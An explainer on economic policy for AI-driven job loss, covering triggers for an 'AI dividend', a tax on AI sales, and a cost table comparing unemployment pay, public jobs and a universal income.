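A trigger based on unemployment alone could start an AI dividend when AI was not the cause. It would have done so in April 2020, when the pandemic pushed US unemployment to almost 15 percent. It could also miss job losses that AI did cause, because unemployment can fall when people give up looking for work. A trigger could also require a fall, lasting a year or more, in the labor share or in the number of working-age people with jobs. That would reduce false alarms but delay payments.

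Payments that grew with job losses would work better than an all-or-nothing trigger, which could end everyone's payment when unemployment fell from 6.0 to 5.9 percent. If each adult received $100 a month for every percentage point of unemployment above 5 percent, the payment at 7 percent unemployment would be $200 a month and would cost $648 billion a year. Paying $1,000 a month to only the 12 million unemployed people would cost about $143 billion a year.

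A token tax could not fund the dividend at today's level of AI use. A 3 percent tax on AI sales would raise $6 billion a year, and ten years of saved revenue would pay for the dividend for about five weeks. But AI sales would probably be much larger by the time AI had put so many people out of work. At sales of $5 trillion, the tax would raise $150 billion. That would cover the payments to unemployed people but less than a quarter of the universal dividend.

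### Which tool suits which kind of job loss?

The best choice depends on how many people are out of work and for how long. The table compares yearly costs in today's dollars, with unemployment pay set at half of a $40,000 wage. The first two columns match the numbers of people out of work in Dynan and colleagues' job-loss scenarios, and the last assumes that four-fifths of the labor force has no work.

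| | 3 million out of work | 10 million out of work | 136 million out of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment pay of $20,000 | $60 billion | $200 billion | $2.7 trillion |
| Public jobs at $50,000 | $150 billion | $500 billion | $6.8 trillion |
| $15,000 for every resident | $5.1 trillion | $5.1 trillion | $5.1 trillion |

For temporary job loss, longer unemployment benefits are the best fit, because the spending ends when employers start hiring again.

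If some occupations shrink permanently while others grow, wage insurance and well-designed training help people move between them. Public jobs and earlier retirement suit people who can't move, such as a 60-year-old in a town with few employers. A universal income would give these people less than unemployment pay does, and most of the money would go to people who still had jobs.

If nearly all jobs disappeared, targeted aid would no longer make sense. In the table, unemployment pay still costs less than a universal income, but it depends on past wages, and a growing number of people would never have earned any. Public jobs would cost more than a universal income, and machines could do much of the work better. The simplest solution would then be a regular payment to everyone, funded by taxes on capital or by public ownership.

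A tax can wait until AI companies are making large profits, but a public fund that buys shares in them gains most by buying early. If the government bought $1 trillion of shares and their value then rose tenfold, the fund could pay each resident about $1,170 a year. If it bought $1 trillion of shares after the rise, it could pay only about $117 a year.
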